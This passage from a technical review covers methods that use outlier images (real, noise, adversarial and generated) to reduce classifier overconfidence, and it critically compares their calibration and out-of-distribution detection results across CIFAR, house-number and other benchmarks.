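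These changes are meant to improve detection, and it is less clear whether they help calibration. A lynx is not a cat, so any prediction for it is wrong and $1/K$ remains the proper confidence. An adaptive target may still help in-domain, because training with it is less likely to flatten the network's predictions for real cats.

Another approach represents the evidence that an input is out-of-domain separately from the class probabilities. Bitterwolf and colleagues compare Outlier Exposure with two methods that do this. One trains an extra class for outliers. The other trains the network so that the energy, $-\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, is low on in-domain inputs and high on outliers. Adding 10 to every logit $z_k$ lowers the energy by 10 but does not change the softmax probabilities, so the same logits can encode both kinds of information.

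The table below gives the optimal confidence of each method for the earlier example, with ten classes, a true class probability of 0.95 and $r = 0.25$. A proof by Bitterwolf and colleagues implies that the energy method's optimal class probabilities are those of an ordinary classifier. The remaining columns contain their measurements with OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as the source of outliers. "Outliers accepted" is the average share of outliers that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of in-domain images.

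| Method | Optimal confidence in the example | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Outliers accepted, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Outliers accepted, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.95 | 95.2% | 53.0% | 77.2% | 67.6% |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.78 | 95.1% | 15.2% | 77.2% | 35.0% |
| Extra class | 0.76 | 95.2% | 16.5% | 77.6% | 33.3% |
| Energy | 0.95 | 94.1% | 18.6% | 73.5% | 35.9% |

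The three methods that use outliers detect them about equally well, although their ideal confidences differ by up to 19 percentage points. Detection results are therefore little help in choosing one for calibration. The energy method avoids in-domain underconfidence in theory, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by almost 4 points. It also does not lower the softmax confidence on unrelated inputs, so a system that uses it has to check the energy as well.

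Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained a classifier together with a separate output for the probability that an input is in-domain. Combining the two outputs by the formula for $q_k$ gives the ideal prediction of Outlier Exposure, and detection was again similar. The separate output helps with calibration because a user can adjust the assumed share of outliers after training. If training used equal shares of in-domain examples and outliers but only 1% of inputs in use are outliers, the ratio in the example drops from 0.25 to 0.0025 and the combined confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.948. A network trained only for uniform predictions can't be adjusted this way, because its confidence doesn't separate uncertainty about the class from uncertainty about the domain.

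The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, the original auxiliary dataset, withdrew it after other researchers pointed out offensive pictures, so Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages for their main experiments. With a replacement dataset, results still depend on which outliers are used in training. *GAFD-CC* (2025) lists heavy computation and bias towards the kinds of outlier seen in training among the reasons to prefer methods that work on an already trained network. Li and colleagues similarly found that exposure to other images did not improve detection of handwritten digits used as test outliers, although it helped on most of the other datasets.

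## Choosing or generating the out-of-domain examples

An out-of-domain term acts directly only on its training examples, so these must lie where they affect the network's predictions on as many other unfamiliar inputs as possible, without overlapping too much with the in-domain data.

### Near and far outliers in two dimensions

Lee and colleagues illustrated how the choice of outliers affects a network's confidence, using two classes in the plane, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 units to give uniform predictions on 100 outliers spread over a square from −50 to 50 in each direction. The network remained overconfident in regions near the two classes. When the 100 outliers came from a smaller square, from −20 to 20, the network was confident only on the two classes. Its predictions were close to uniform in the rest of the large square,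 including the parts where it had seen no outliers.

The smaller square has 16% of the area of the larger one, so only about 16 of the 100 widely spread points would fall inside it. Lee and colleagues expected that more points would make the large square work as well, but the number needed grows quickly with the dimension. In ten dimensions, only about one in 10,000 widely spread points would fall inside a box with the same proportions, and a CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions. Lee and colleagues therefore recommended outliers close to the in-domain data, hoping that low confidence at the edge of the data would spread outwards.

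Low confidence does not always spread beyond the training outliers. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, but placed the training outliers close around the two classes. The network was highly confident at many points farther out. This is consistent with the proof about ReLU networks, because uniform targets near the data do not force classes to tie for the steepest logit farther away. The high confidence farther out disappeared when the outliers covered the whole square.

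As a remedy, Vernekar and colleagues suggest adding a class for outliers. The network can then become certain that an input far from the data is an outlier, which only requires the extra class to have the steepest logit. This worked in their two-dimensional experiments, but they could not prove that training always leads to such a solution.

### Which outliers carry over to unseen images

Lee and colleagues also tested whether training on one set of real images helps with other sets. They set a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of in-domain images and counted how many unrelated images fell below it.

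| Classifier | Training outliers | Test images | Rejected, ordinary training | Rejected, trained with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 99.9% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 49.0% | 100.0% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 56.1% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | House numbers | 13.7% | 99.8% |
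| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | TinyImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | LSUN (scenes) | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Gaussian noise | 2.8% | 3.3% |

The house-number classifier learned something that applies to photographs in general, whereas the CIFAR-10 classifier apparently learned only to recognise house numbers, and became slightly worse at rejecting other photographs. A near-perfect result on the outliers used in training is therefore poor evidence of how well a classifier will reject other outliers.

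A classifier with an extra class, trained with house numbers as the out-of-domain examples, rejected 99.6% of house numbers but none of the TinyImageNet, LSUN or noise images. Vernekar and colleagues suggest that badly placed generated samples may explain Lee and colleagues' poor results with an extra class, but this comparison used real images.

### Real auxiliary datasets

A large, varied collection of real images is the simplest way to avoid such narrow learning. Hendrycks and colleagues found that variety mattered more than size. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with some of the CIFAR-100 classes as outliers and measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect detector. The area was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. Using only 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images made detection negligibly worse, but a CIFAR-100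 classifier gained almost nothing from CIFAR-10 as its outlier set.

The training outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis. It mattered more that the training outliers were close to the in-domain data, at least for text, where the network could otherwise tell the two sources apart by superficial cues. But training can focus too much on close examples. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, detection improved on the hardest test images and became slightly worse on noise.

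Suitable real outliers are hardest to find when the classes differ only in fine details. *BootOOD* (2025) argues that even a carefully chosen collection may not reflect such small differences, and that having to handle many kinds of outlier can reduce a classifier's in-domain accuracy.

### Random and adversarial noise

Noise images don't have to be collected, and they almost never overlap with real images. Hein and colleagues made half of their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing every pixel at random. They then blurred the images to give them some larger-scale structure and restored the contrast. Their penalty is the logarithm of the network's confidence, which is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability.

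A network can satisfy this penalty on the noise images and still be overconfident on slightly different ones. Hein and colleagues' second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), therefore searches around each noise image $z$ for the version $u$ with the highest confidence, and applies the penalty there:

$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{noise}} \Bigl[ \max_{\|u - z\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \; \log \max_k p_k(u) \Bigr]$$

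Under the constraint, each pixel can change by at most $\epsilon = 0.3$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The search takes 40 small steps in directions that raise the confidence, so training is much slower than with plain noise. Hein and colleagues used a stronger search of 200 steps for the test on adversarial noise. The table gives the mean confidence of their CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise | Adversarial noise (ACET) |
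|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (in-domain) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| LSUN classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| ImageNet, without similar classes | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.744 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

Both methods reach the ideal confidence of 0.1 on noise, but only ACET also succeeds on adversarial noise. Neither has any real effect on unrelated photographs, which look much more like the training data. The large drop in confidence on house numbers is an exception, perhaps because those images have smoother backgrounds and simpler shapes.

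The in-domain results are as expected for outliers that do not overlap with the data. The three networks had accuracies of 91.1%, 91.1% and 91.6%, and their mean confidence exceeded their accuracy by 3.8, 3.5 and 3.2 percentage points. The noise did not cause underconfidence, and it removed little of the existing overconfidence.

ACET also increases the distance from the training data at which ReLU networks become highly confident. Hein and colleagues tested this by multiplying noise images by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence. With ACET, the median factor required rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

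### A generator for the edge of the training data

Lee and colleagues wanted outliers closer to the data than noise without having to collect them. They adapted a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks with opposing goals. A generator $G$ turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image comes from the training set. Normally the generator learns to imitate the training data. Lee and colleagues added a term that depends on the classifier:

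$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G} \bigl[ \text{KL}(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)) \bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{in}} \bigl[ \log D(x) \bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G} \bigl[ \log (1 - D(x)) \bigr]$$

- The KL term is small when the classifier's predictions on generated images are nearly uniform. It steers the generator away from images that clearly belong to a class.
- The term with $\log D(x)$ rewards the discriminator for recognising training images. It does not depend on the generator.
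- The term with $\log(1 - D(x))$ rewards the discriminator for recognising generated images. The generator lowers it by making images that pass for training images.

The generator therefore minimises $\beta\,\text{KL} + \log(1 - D)$. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and the classifier has ten digit classes.

| Generated image | $D$ | KL | Generator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing digit, classified with 99% confidence | 0.50 | 3.82 | 3.13 |
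| Static, uniform prediction | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Malformed digit, nearly uniform prediction | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.41 |

The malformed digit has the lowest loss because it looks fairly realistic but fits no class. An image halfway between a 4 and a 9 would have a much higher loss. If the classifier gives each of these two classes 49% and divides the rest equally, the KL term is 2.63. The objective therefore favours images that are equally unlike all classes over images that resemble two of them, a distinction that cannot be seen in experiments with only two classes.

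Training alternates between updating the discriminator, the generator and the classifier. The classifier minimises the confidence loss with the generated images as outliers, so it and the generator both minimise the KL term. The discriminator's updates raise the objective, which invalidates Lee and colleagues' argument that the procedure must converge because it steadily lowers the objective.

Using generated images as outliers partly solved the problem with CIFAR-10. The classifier rejected 35.0% of TinyImageNet images and 39.1% of LSUN images, about four times as many as when house numbers were the outliers. For the house-number classifier, real photographs still worked slightly better than generated images, since it rejected 100% of LSUN images with the photographs and 98.9% with the generated images. Lee and colleagues also tried to make the generated images more varied by penalising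 similarity between them. On CIFAR-10, this penalty raised the rejection rate for LSUN to 49.1% but lowered the rate for house numbers from 25.4% to 13.2%.

For the networks trained with the generator, Lee and colleagues measured in-domain calibration as well as detection:

| Dataset | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, with generator | ECE, ordinary training and temperature scaling | ECE, with generator and temperature scaling |
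|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.185 | 0.146 | 0.071 | 0.062 |
| House numbers | 0.053 | 0.051 | 0.028 | 0.014 |

The generator lowered the ECE in every comparison, so an out-of-domain term can improve in-domain calibration when the network starts out overconfident. However, temperature scaling alone lowered the ECE much more. Part of the generator's improvement on CIFAR-10 may come from the rise in accuracy from 80.1% to 81.4%, since higher accuracy at the same confidence reduces overconfidence.

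The detection results depend on favourable tuning, because Lee and colleagues chose their settings using images from each test dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues instead ran the published code with its default settings and used one network for all tests. On CIFAR-10, the generator raised the average AUROC only from 0.881 to 0.896, while fine-tuning the same network with real outliers raised it to 0.972.

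### Gaps in the generated boundary

In Lee and colleagues' demonstration with two Gaussian classes, the generated points lay around the edge of the data. Vernekar and colleagues object that the classifier had already trained on outliers near the data, so the KL term could guide the generator to places where the classifier had learned to be uncertain. The generator is supposed to produce such outliers, so in practice nobody has them in advance.

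When Vernekar and colleagues trained all three networks together from the start, the generated points were close to the data but covered only part of its edge, even after much tuning. They found the same with data on the surface of a sphere in three dimensions. They attribute this to the objective, which rewards points where the classifier is uncertain but does not require them to surround the data. A generator can therefore keep producing points on one side of the data while the classifier stays overconfident on the other. Covering the edge of image data, which has thousands of dimensions, is probably much harder.

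Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, reverse the generator's goal by training it to produce images that differ from the training data but receive high confidence. The classifier then learns to give uniform predictions on these images. This resembles the search in ACET, but it uses a trained network and isn't restricted to the area around a noise image. With CIFAR-10 as the in-domain data, the average AUROC was about 12% higher than with Lee and colleagues' generator. The proof about ReLU networks also applies to this method because it still uses uniform targets.

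Another repair replaces the GAN with a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the code, and its decoder turns codes back into images. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, use it to make outliers in two ways:

- They shift a training image $x$ to $x + \beta v$, where $v$ is a random direction perpendicular to all the changes that the decoder can make near $x$, and $\beta$ here is a distance between 0.1 and 1. Such images leave the surface on which realistic images lie.
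- They decode codes from the surface of an ellipsoid that encloses 95% of the training codes. Such images remain on the surface of realistic images but lie at the edge of the data.

Because every training image can serve as a starting point, the shifted images surround the data more evenly than the GAN's images do. Full coverage still takes many images, because a digit image with 784 pixels and a code of eight numbers has 776 independent perpendicular directions.

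Vernekar and colleagues' classifier has an extra class for outliers. When trained on small greyscale pictures of clothing, it accepted 4.1% of handwritten digits at the threshold that accepts 95% of clothing, compared with 87.4% for Lee and colleagues' method. In-domain accuracy fell from 91.9% to 91.2%. The advantage disappeared in a harder test, where a classifier trained on the digits 0 to 4 accepted 23.0% of the digits 5 to 9, compared with 21.9% for Lee and colleagues' method. Vernekar and colleagues tested only greyscale images and measured detection, not calibration.

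### Recent generators and their calibration

Newer methods often generate outliers with diffusion models, which produce much more realistic images than the GANs of 2017. *GOOD* (2025) uses a classifier to steer a diffusion model towards regions with little training data, and reports better detection. It notes that the diffusion model's own training data may limit the variety of the outliers. *BOOD* (2025) constructs outliers among the classifier's internal features, then uses a diffusion model to turn them into images. Its added loss acts on the energy, so it can improve detection without lowering confidence. For text, *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write the outliers, and also evaluates detection.

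Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) also report in-domain ECE in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*. They compress the training images into codes with an autoencoder, then divide the space of codes into one cell per image using optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions with the least total movement. They select the 10% of cell boundaries where the codes on the two sides point in the most different directions. They mix the codes from both sides of each selected boundary, decode the result into a blended image, and train the classifier to give every class equal probability on it. The selection ignores class labels, so some blends may combine two images of the same class and still belong to that class.

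These blended outliers are close to CIFAR-10. Their Fréchet inception distance from it, which measures how much the features of two image collections differ, is 2.45, compared with 5.73 for the real images of Outlier Exposure and 7.49 for ACET's adversarial noise. An ordinary classifier's mean confidence on the blended outliers was 91%, which is far too high for out-of-domain images.

The following table gives the results for CIFAR-100. VOS is a method that creates outliers among the network's internal features.

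| Method | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Difference | Reported ECE | Confidence on CIFAR-10 | Confidence on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.770 | 0.830 | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.563 | 0.483 |
| Noise | 0.690 | 0.804 | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.627 | 0.630 |
| ACET | 0.741 | 0.838 | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.654 | 0.629 |
| VOS | 0.764 | 0.854 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.623 | 0.588 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.744 | 0.840 | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.650 | 0.526 |
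| Optimal transport | 0.723 | 0.839 | 0.116 | 0.069 | 0.619 | 0.093 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that their method reduces overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs without harming in-domain calibration, but their numbers do not support the second claim. ECE cannot be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so a network with the accuracy and mean confidence in the last row must have an ECE of at least 0.116, not 0.069. The mismatch is larger on ImageNet, where an accuracy of 73.6% and a mean confidence of 88.9% imply an ECE of at least 0.153, but the reported ECE is 0.027. The ECEs reported on ImageNet for the other methods, including ordinary training, are also too low for their accuracy and mean confidence. At least some of these numbers must be wrong or come from different networks or test images.

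If the accuracies and mean confidences are correct, every outlier method in the table made the CIFAR-100 classifier more overconfident in-domain, whereas the formula for the ideal network predicts underconfidence or no change. This is probably because the networks still fitted their training images closely, so their confidence stayed high while their accuracy on new images fell. Results on smaller tasks were better. For house numbers, Outlier Exposure lowered the ECE from 0.021 to 0.013, and optimal transport lowered it to 0.017.

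Results on unrelated images also vary between studies. Training with noise lowered the CIFAR-100 classifier's confidence on images of house numbers from 0.570 to 0.290 in Hein and colleagues' experiments, but raised it from 0.483 to 0.630 in Tang and colleagues'. Training details can evidently matter as much as the choice of outliers.

Wherever the outliers come from, some inputs are hard to identify as in-domain or out-of-domain. *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference* (2024) warns that lowering confidence on outliers may worsen in-domain calibration by changing the network's predictions on these inputs. The paper proposes a second network that rejects inputs for which it predicts a large gap between confidence and accuracy. This can improve calibration on the accepted inputs, but a person or another system has to handle the rest.

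## Cosine similarity between in-domain and out-of-domain predictions

*On the Importance of Regularisation & Auxiliary Information in OOD Detection* (Mitros and Mac Namee, 2021) proposed two losses that compare the network's predictions for an out-of-domain example and an in-domain example, whereas uniform targets apply to each out-of-domain prediction separately. Both losses use the cosine similarity of the two predictions, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they give probability to entirely different classes. The idea comes from contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar internal features to related inputs, such as two altered copies of one photograph, and different features to unrelated inputs. The two losses compare class probabilities instead of features.

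The formulas do not make clear whether training should lower or raise the cosine similarity. The direction determines whether the network becomes more or less confident on out-of-domain examples.

### The ContReg loss

The simpler loss, ContReg, adds the cosine to the cross-entropy. With $p$ for the prediction on an in-domain example and $q$ for the prediction on an out-of-domain one, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E} \bigl[ -\log p(y \mid x) \bigr] + \lambda \cos(p, q), \qquad \cos(p, q) = \frac{\sum_k p_k q_k}{\|p\| \, \|q\|},$$

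where $\|q\| = \sqrt{\sum_k q_k^2}$ is the length of $q$. In each training step, the network computes its logits for a labelled in-domain example and an unlabelled out-of-domain one, and the softmax turns them into probabilities. The cross-entropy uses only the in-domain example. The cosine depends on both, so its gradient changes both predictions.

The paper defines $p$ and $q$ inconsistently. Its text defines each as the maximum softmax probability, a single number such as 0.9, but its pseudocode uses the full softmax output, with one probability per class. Only the full output makes sense in a regularisation term. The cosine of two positive numbers $a$ and $b$ is $ab/(ab) = 1$, so with single maximum probabilities the added term would always equal $\lambda$ and could not affect training. If $p$ and $q$ were instead lists of the maximum probabilities in a batch, halving every out-of-domain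 confidence would leave the cosine unchanged, so the term could not control how high those confidences are. A later doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Neural Networks for Out of Distribution Detection* (Mitros, 2022), also uses the full softmax output.

### Confident predictions have the lowest average cosine

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an in-domain example the probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The table compares this prediction with three possible out-of-domain predictions. The last column gives the average cosine when in-domain predictions have these same probabilities but the 0.9 falls on each class equally often.

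| Out-of-domain prediction | Cosine with (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | Average over the three classes |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) | 0.11 | 0.41 |

For this single pair, the cosine is lowest when the out-of-domain prediction is a confident prediction of a different class. A confident out-of-domain prediction will sometimes match the class of the in-domain prediction it is paired with, giving a cosine of 1, but its average cosine is still well below that of a uniform prediction.

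The same holds for any number of classes. The paper does not include this calculation, which follows from the published formula. Suppose that in-domain predictions are nearly certain, so that $p$ is close to 1 for some class $k$ and close to 0 for the others. Then $\|p\|$ is close to 1, and the cosine is approximately $q_k / \|q\|$. If the classes are equally common and training pairs the examples at random, each class $k$ has probability $1/K$. Since the $q_k$ add up to one, the average cosine is

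$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{q_k}{\|q\|} = \frac{1}{K \|q\|}.$$

The length $\|q\|$ ranges from $1/\sqrt{K}$ for a uniform prediction to 1 for a certain one, so the average cosine falls from $1/\sqrt{K}$ to $1/K$ as the prediction becomes more confident. For ten classes, with the remaining probability split equally among the other nine, the average cosine is 0.32 at 10% confidence, 0.19 at 50%, 0.11 at 90% and 0.10 at 100%.

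A positive $\lambda$ therefore favours confident predictions on out-of-domain examples, which is the opposite of what calibration on unrelated inputs requires, while a negative $\lambda$ favours uniform predictions. If some classes are more common than others, the average cosine is highest when $q$ is proportional to the class frequencies and lowest when $q$ gives all its probability to the rarest class. A positive $\lambda$ would then train the network to assign out-of-domain examples confidently to the rarest class.

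### The sign used in the experiments

Mitros and Mac Namee say that one usually chooses $\lambda$ on a validation set, and single out $\lambda = -1$. They describe this case as a minimax problem similar to adversarial training, but faster because it does not require a search for the worst change to each input. The loss is then the cross-entropy minus the cosine. Minimising it raises the cosine, which makes out-of-domain predictions more uniform. The same weights minimise the whole expression, so there is no opposing player as in a true minimax problem.

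The stated goal is to increase the "cosine angle" between in-domain and out-of-domain data. This agrees with $\lambda = -1$ if it means increasing the cosine, but increasing the angle requires a positive $\lambda$, because a larger angle has a smaller cosine. According to the thesis, the term separates the two kinds of prediction, which also suggests a positive $\lambda$.

The paper does not give the value of $\lambda$ used in the experiments, and neither does the front page of Mitros and Mac Namee's code repository. The results suggest that it was negative. A CIFAR-100 classifier trained with house numbers as outliers separated them from in-domain images by confidence with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.714 for the baseline. A positive $\lambda$ should have raised the confidence on house numbers and made them harder to separate. The experiment code may also differ from the published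 formula in some other way.

### Weak gradients and in-domain underconfidence

Even with a negative $\lambda$, the cosine does little to correct extremely confident predictions. The slope of the average cosine with respect to the logit of class $j$ is

$$-\frac{q_j \bigl( q_j - \|q\|^2 \bigr)}{K \|q\|^3}.$$

If a ten-class network assigns 99% probability to one class and splits the rest equally, the slope of the cosine term with respect to the top logit has a magnitude of 0.001. The slope of the KL divergence from the uniform distribution is 0.89, almost 900 times as large. At 50% confidence, the magnitudes are 0.076 for the cosine term and 0.40 for the KL divergence. The cosine term would therefore be slow to correct a trained network that is very overconfident on the outliers. This matters less for a network trained from random weights, which can learn to be uncertain about the outliers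 before it becomes confident on them.

The cosine term also affects in-domain predictions directly. Once the out-of-domain prediction is uniform, its cosine with any in-domain prediction $p$ is $1/(\sqrt{K}\,\|p\|)$. When $\lambda$ is negative, a higher cosine lowers the loss, and the network can raise the cosine by making $p$ more uniform. For example, if there are ten classes and the most likely one has a true probability of 0.95, with the rest split equally, the confidence that minimises the loss at $\lambda = -1$ is 0.92, which is almost 3 percentage points too low. The cosine term causes this underconfidence even when the in-domain and out-of-domain examples lie far apart, whereas the KL term causes it only where they overlap.

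A large network may not show this effect, because it can fit every training label exactly. When an example's label is certain, higher confidence in this ten-class case always improves the cross-entropy more than it worsens the cosine term. The network can then stay overconfident in-domain, as it would under ordinary training.

### The ContRank loss

The second loss, ContRank, has no cross-entropy. For a pair of examples, it is

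$$\mathcal{L} = \max \bigl( 0,\; \gamma + \cos(p, q) \bigr) + \lambda_1 \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Bigl| q_k - \frac{1}{K} \Bigr| + \lambda_2 \, \| y\,p - \alpha \|_2.$$

- The term with $\gamma$, called the margin, is meant to keep the two predictions apart.
- The $\ell_1$ term, a sum of absolute differences, pulls the out-of-domain prediction towards $1/K$ for every class.
- The $\ell_2$ term, the length of a vector of differences, pulls the probability of the correct in-domain class towards a chosen value $\alpha$. Here $y$ is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so $y\,p$ keeps only the probability of that class.

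In contrastive learning, a margin stops the loss from pushing two inputs further apart once they are far enough apart. The published margin cannot do this for $\gamma > 0$. Softmax probabilities are never negative, so neither is their cosine, and $\gamma + \cos(p, q)$ is always positive. The maximum then has no effect, and the term equals the cosine plus a constant. Its gradient is the same as that of the ContReg term with $\lambda = 1$, regardless of $\gamma$.

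For $\gamma = 0.5$ and the in-domain prediction from the three-class example, the term is 1.5 for an identical out-of-domain prediction, 1.14 for a uniform one and 0.61 for a confident prediction of another class. Mitros describes a margin that acts when the cosine exceeds $\gamma$, which would be $\max(0, \cos(p, q) - \gamma)$. This version gives 0.5, 0.14 and 0, so it doesn't penalise the last prediction. Averaged over the three in-domain classes, it gives 0.17 for a confident out-of-domain prediction and 0.14 for a uniform one, so the uniform prediction has a slightly lower penalty at this value of $\gamma$. The published sign would work for internal features, which can have negative entries and a cosine as low as −1, and the formula may have come from there.

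The published margin term, by contrast, favours confident out-of-domain predictions over uniform ones on average, so it works against the $\ell_1$ term. The $\ell_1$ term easily outweighs the margin term unless its weight, $\lambda_1$, is very small. For ten classes and nearly certain in-domain predictions, $\lambda_1 = 0.2$ is enough to make the uniform prediction optimal under the published formula. ContRank should then behave much like ordinary training with a uniform target for outliers, except in how it learns the in-domain classes.

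### The in-domain target in ContRank

The paper calls $\alpha$ the desired in-domain accuracy, whereas the thesis calls it the desired confidence. Accuracy and confidence are equal in a calibrated classifier, but choosing $\alpha$ does not make them equal. If $\alpha$ is 0.95 and the network learns to predict with 95% confidence, it is calibrated only if it is also right on 95% of new inputs. ContRank reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so an average confidence of 95% would make it overconfident by 6 percentage points.

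The formula also does not specify how to subtract the single number $\alpha$ from a list of $K$ numbers, and the choice affects calibration. An example is the earlier set of similar-looking pictures, of which 70% show cats and 30% show dogs, with $\alpha = 0.95$.

If the term compares only the probability of the correct class with $\alpha$, it is an absolute difference. Raising the probability of "cat" from 0.70 to 0.71 lowers the loss by 0.01 on cat pictures and raises it by 0.01 on dog pictures. Since cats are more common, training keeps raising the probability until it reaches 0.95. The network is then overconfident by 25 percentage points on these pictures, even with unlimited data.

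Subtracting $\alpha$ from every entry of the list turns the zeros for the incorrect classes into $-\alpha$, and with ten classes these entries account for most of the vector's length. The penalty then grows roughly with the square of the difference between $\alpha$ and the probability of the correct class. A squared penalty balances the two groups, and the best probability for "cat" is about 0.68, close to the true 0.70. Cross-entropy gives exactly 0.70 without a target.

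### Results on artificial data

Mitros and Mac Namee first trained a small network on three classes of points in the plane, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The test outliers came from four Gaussians elsewhere in the plane. All the methods classified every in-domain test point correctly, but with ordinary training, the network's confidence separated outliers from in-domain points with an AUROC of only 0.616. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units and averages several predictions, raised this to 0.751. ContReg and ContRank both reached 0.9999.

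In the paper's plots, the ordinary network is uncertain mainly along the boundaries between classes, while the networks trained with the new losses are confident only near the in-domain data. Mitros and Mac Namee conclude that the new losses make a classifier behave like a density estimator, a model of where the training data lie. However, both losses also need training outliers, and the paper describes only the in-domain training data and the two test sets. If the training outliers came from the same four distributions as the test outliers, the near-perfect score would show only that the network had learned to recognise them. Success on two-dimensional data is also weak evidence for success on images, where outliers can differ from the training data in many more ways.

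### Detection on images

For the image experiments, Mitros and Mac Namee trained a 28-layer Wide Residual Network for 300 epochs on each of four datasets. Each network used the training images of one other dataset as outliers:

- CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 classifier
- CIFAR-10 for the classifiers of house numbers and of greyscale clothing pictures
- house numbers for the CIFAR-100 classifier

They tested on different images from the same outlier dataset and on images from two datasets not used in training. One of these was LSUN, from which they used only bedroom scenes.

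The CIFAR-100 classifier's results depended almost entirely on whether it had trained with the outlier dataset. With confidence as the score, ContReg raised the AUROC from 0.714 to 0.997 on house numbers, which the classifier had trained with. On the datasets it had not trained with, the AUROC fell from 0.754 to 0.705 for bedrooms and from 0.734 to 0.729 for CIFAR-10. ContRank's AUROC was even lower on these two, at 0.622 and 0.689.

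The experiments also include a control that combines the cross-entropy with the $\ell_1$ term but omits the cosine. The following table gives the AUROC when the score is the entropy of the prediction, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. Stars mark the datasets that the three methods in the middle columns use as training outliers. SWAG, in the last column, averages predictions over several sets of weights sampled around those from late in training, and needs no outliers.

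| In-domain data | Test outliers | Ordinary training | Cross-entropy and $\ell_1$ | ContReg | ContRank | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100* | 0.863 | 0.957 | 0.927 | 0.949 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.897 | 0.967 | 0.993 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bedrooms | 0.888 | 0.953 | 0.931 | 0.952 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.783 | 0.687 | 0.740 | 0.696 | 0.849 |
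| CIFAR-100 | House numbers* | 0.815 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-100 | Bedrooms | 0.772 | 0.637 | 0.714 | 0.615 | 0.872 |

For the house-number and clothing classifiers, the three methods that used outliers all had cosine similarities of at least 0.998, compared with 0.912 to 0.946 for ordinary training.

ContRank's AUROC was never more than 0.022 away from the control's. This agrees with the analysis of its formula, in which the $\ell_1$ term dominates and the margin adds little. ContReg differed more from the control. It beat the control on four of the 12 dataset combinations and lost on eight, but its gains were larger than its losses. On the eight combinations with unseen outliers, the average AUROC was 0.881 for ordinary training, 0.902 for ContRank, 0.905 for the control and 0.922 for ContReg. SWAG averaged 0.941 on the same combinations without training on any outliers.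 The paper gives only one number for each setting, so small differences may be due to chance.

Mitros and Mac Namee also compare their losses with published results for other methods, and conclude that theirs outperform about half of them. The comparison includes datasets that their own networks had seen in training and the other methods generally had not. When confidence is the score and only the four unseen combinations for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are counted, the average AUROC is 0.838 for ContReg, 0.803 for ContRank, 0.817 for the plain baseline and 0.879 for Outlier Exposure, which trains on much more varied outliers.

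### Why the CIFAR-100 classifier did worse

Mitros and Mac Namee suggest that outliers may be of little use when the in-domain data cover a broader range of features. CIFAR-100 contains many kinds of object, so outliers with similar features would add no information and might conflict with the labelled examples. This could explain why CIFAR-10 images are hard to tell from CIFAR-100 images, but not why training with outliers made the classifier worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images, because the training outliers were house numbers.

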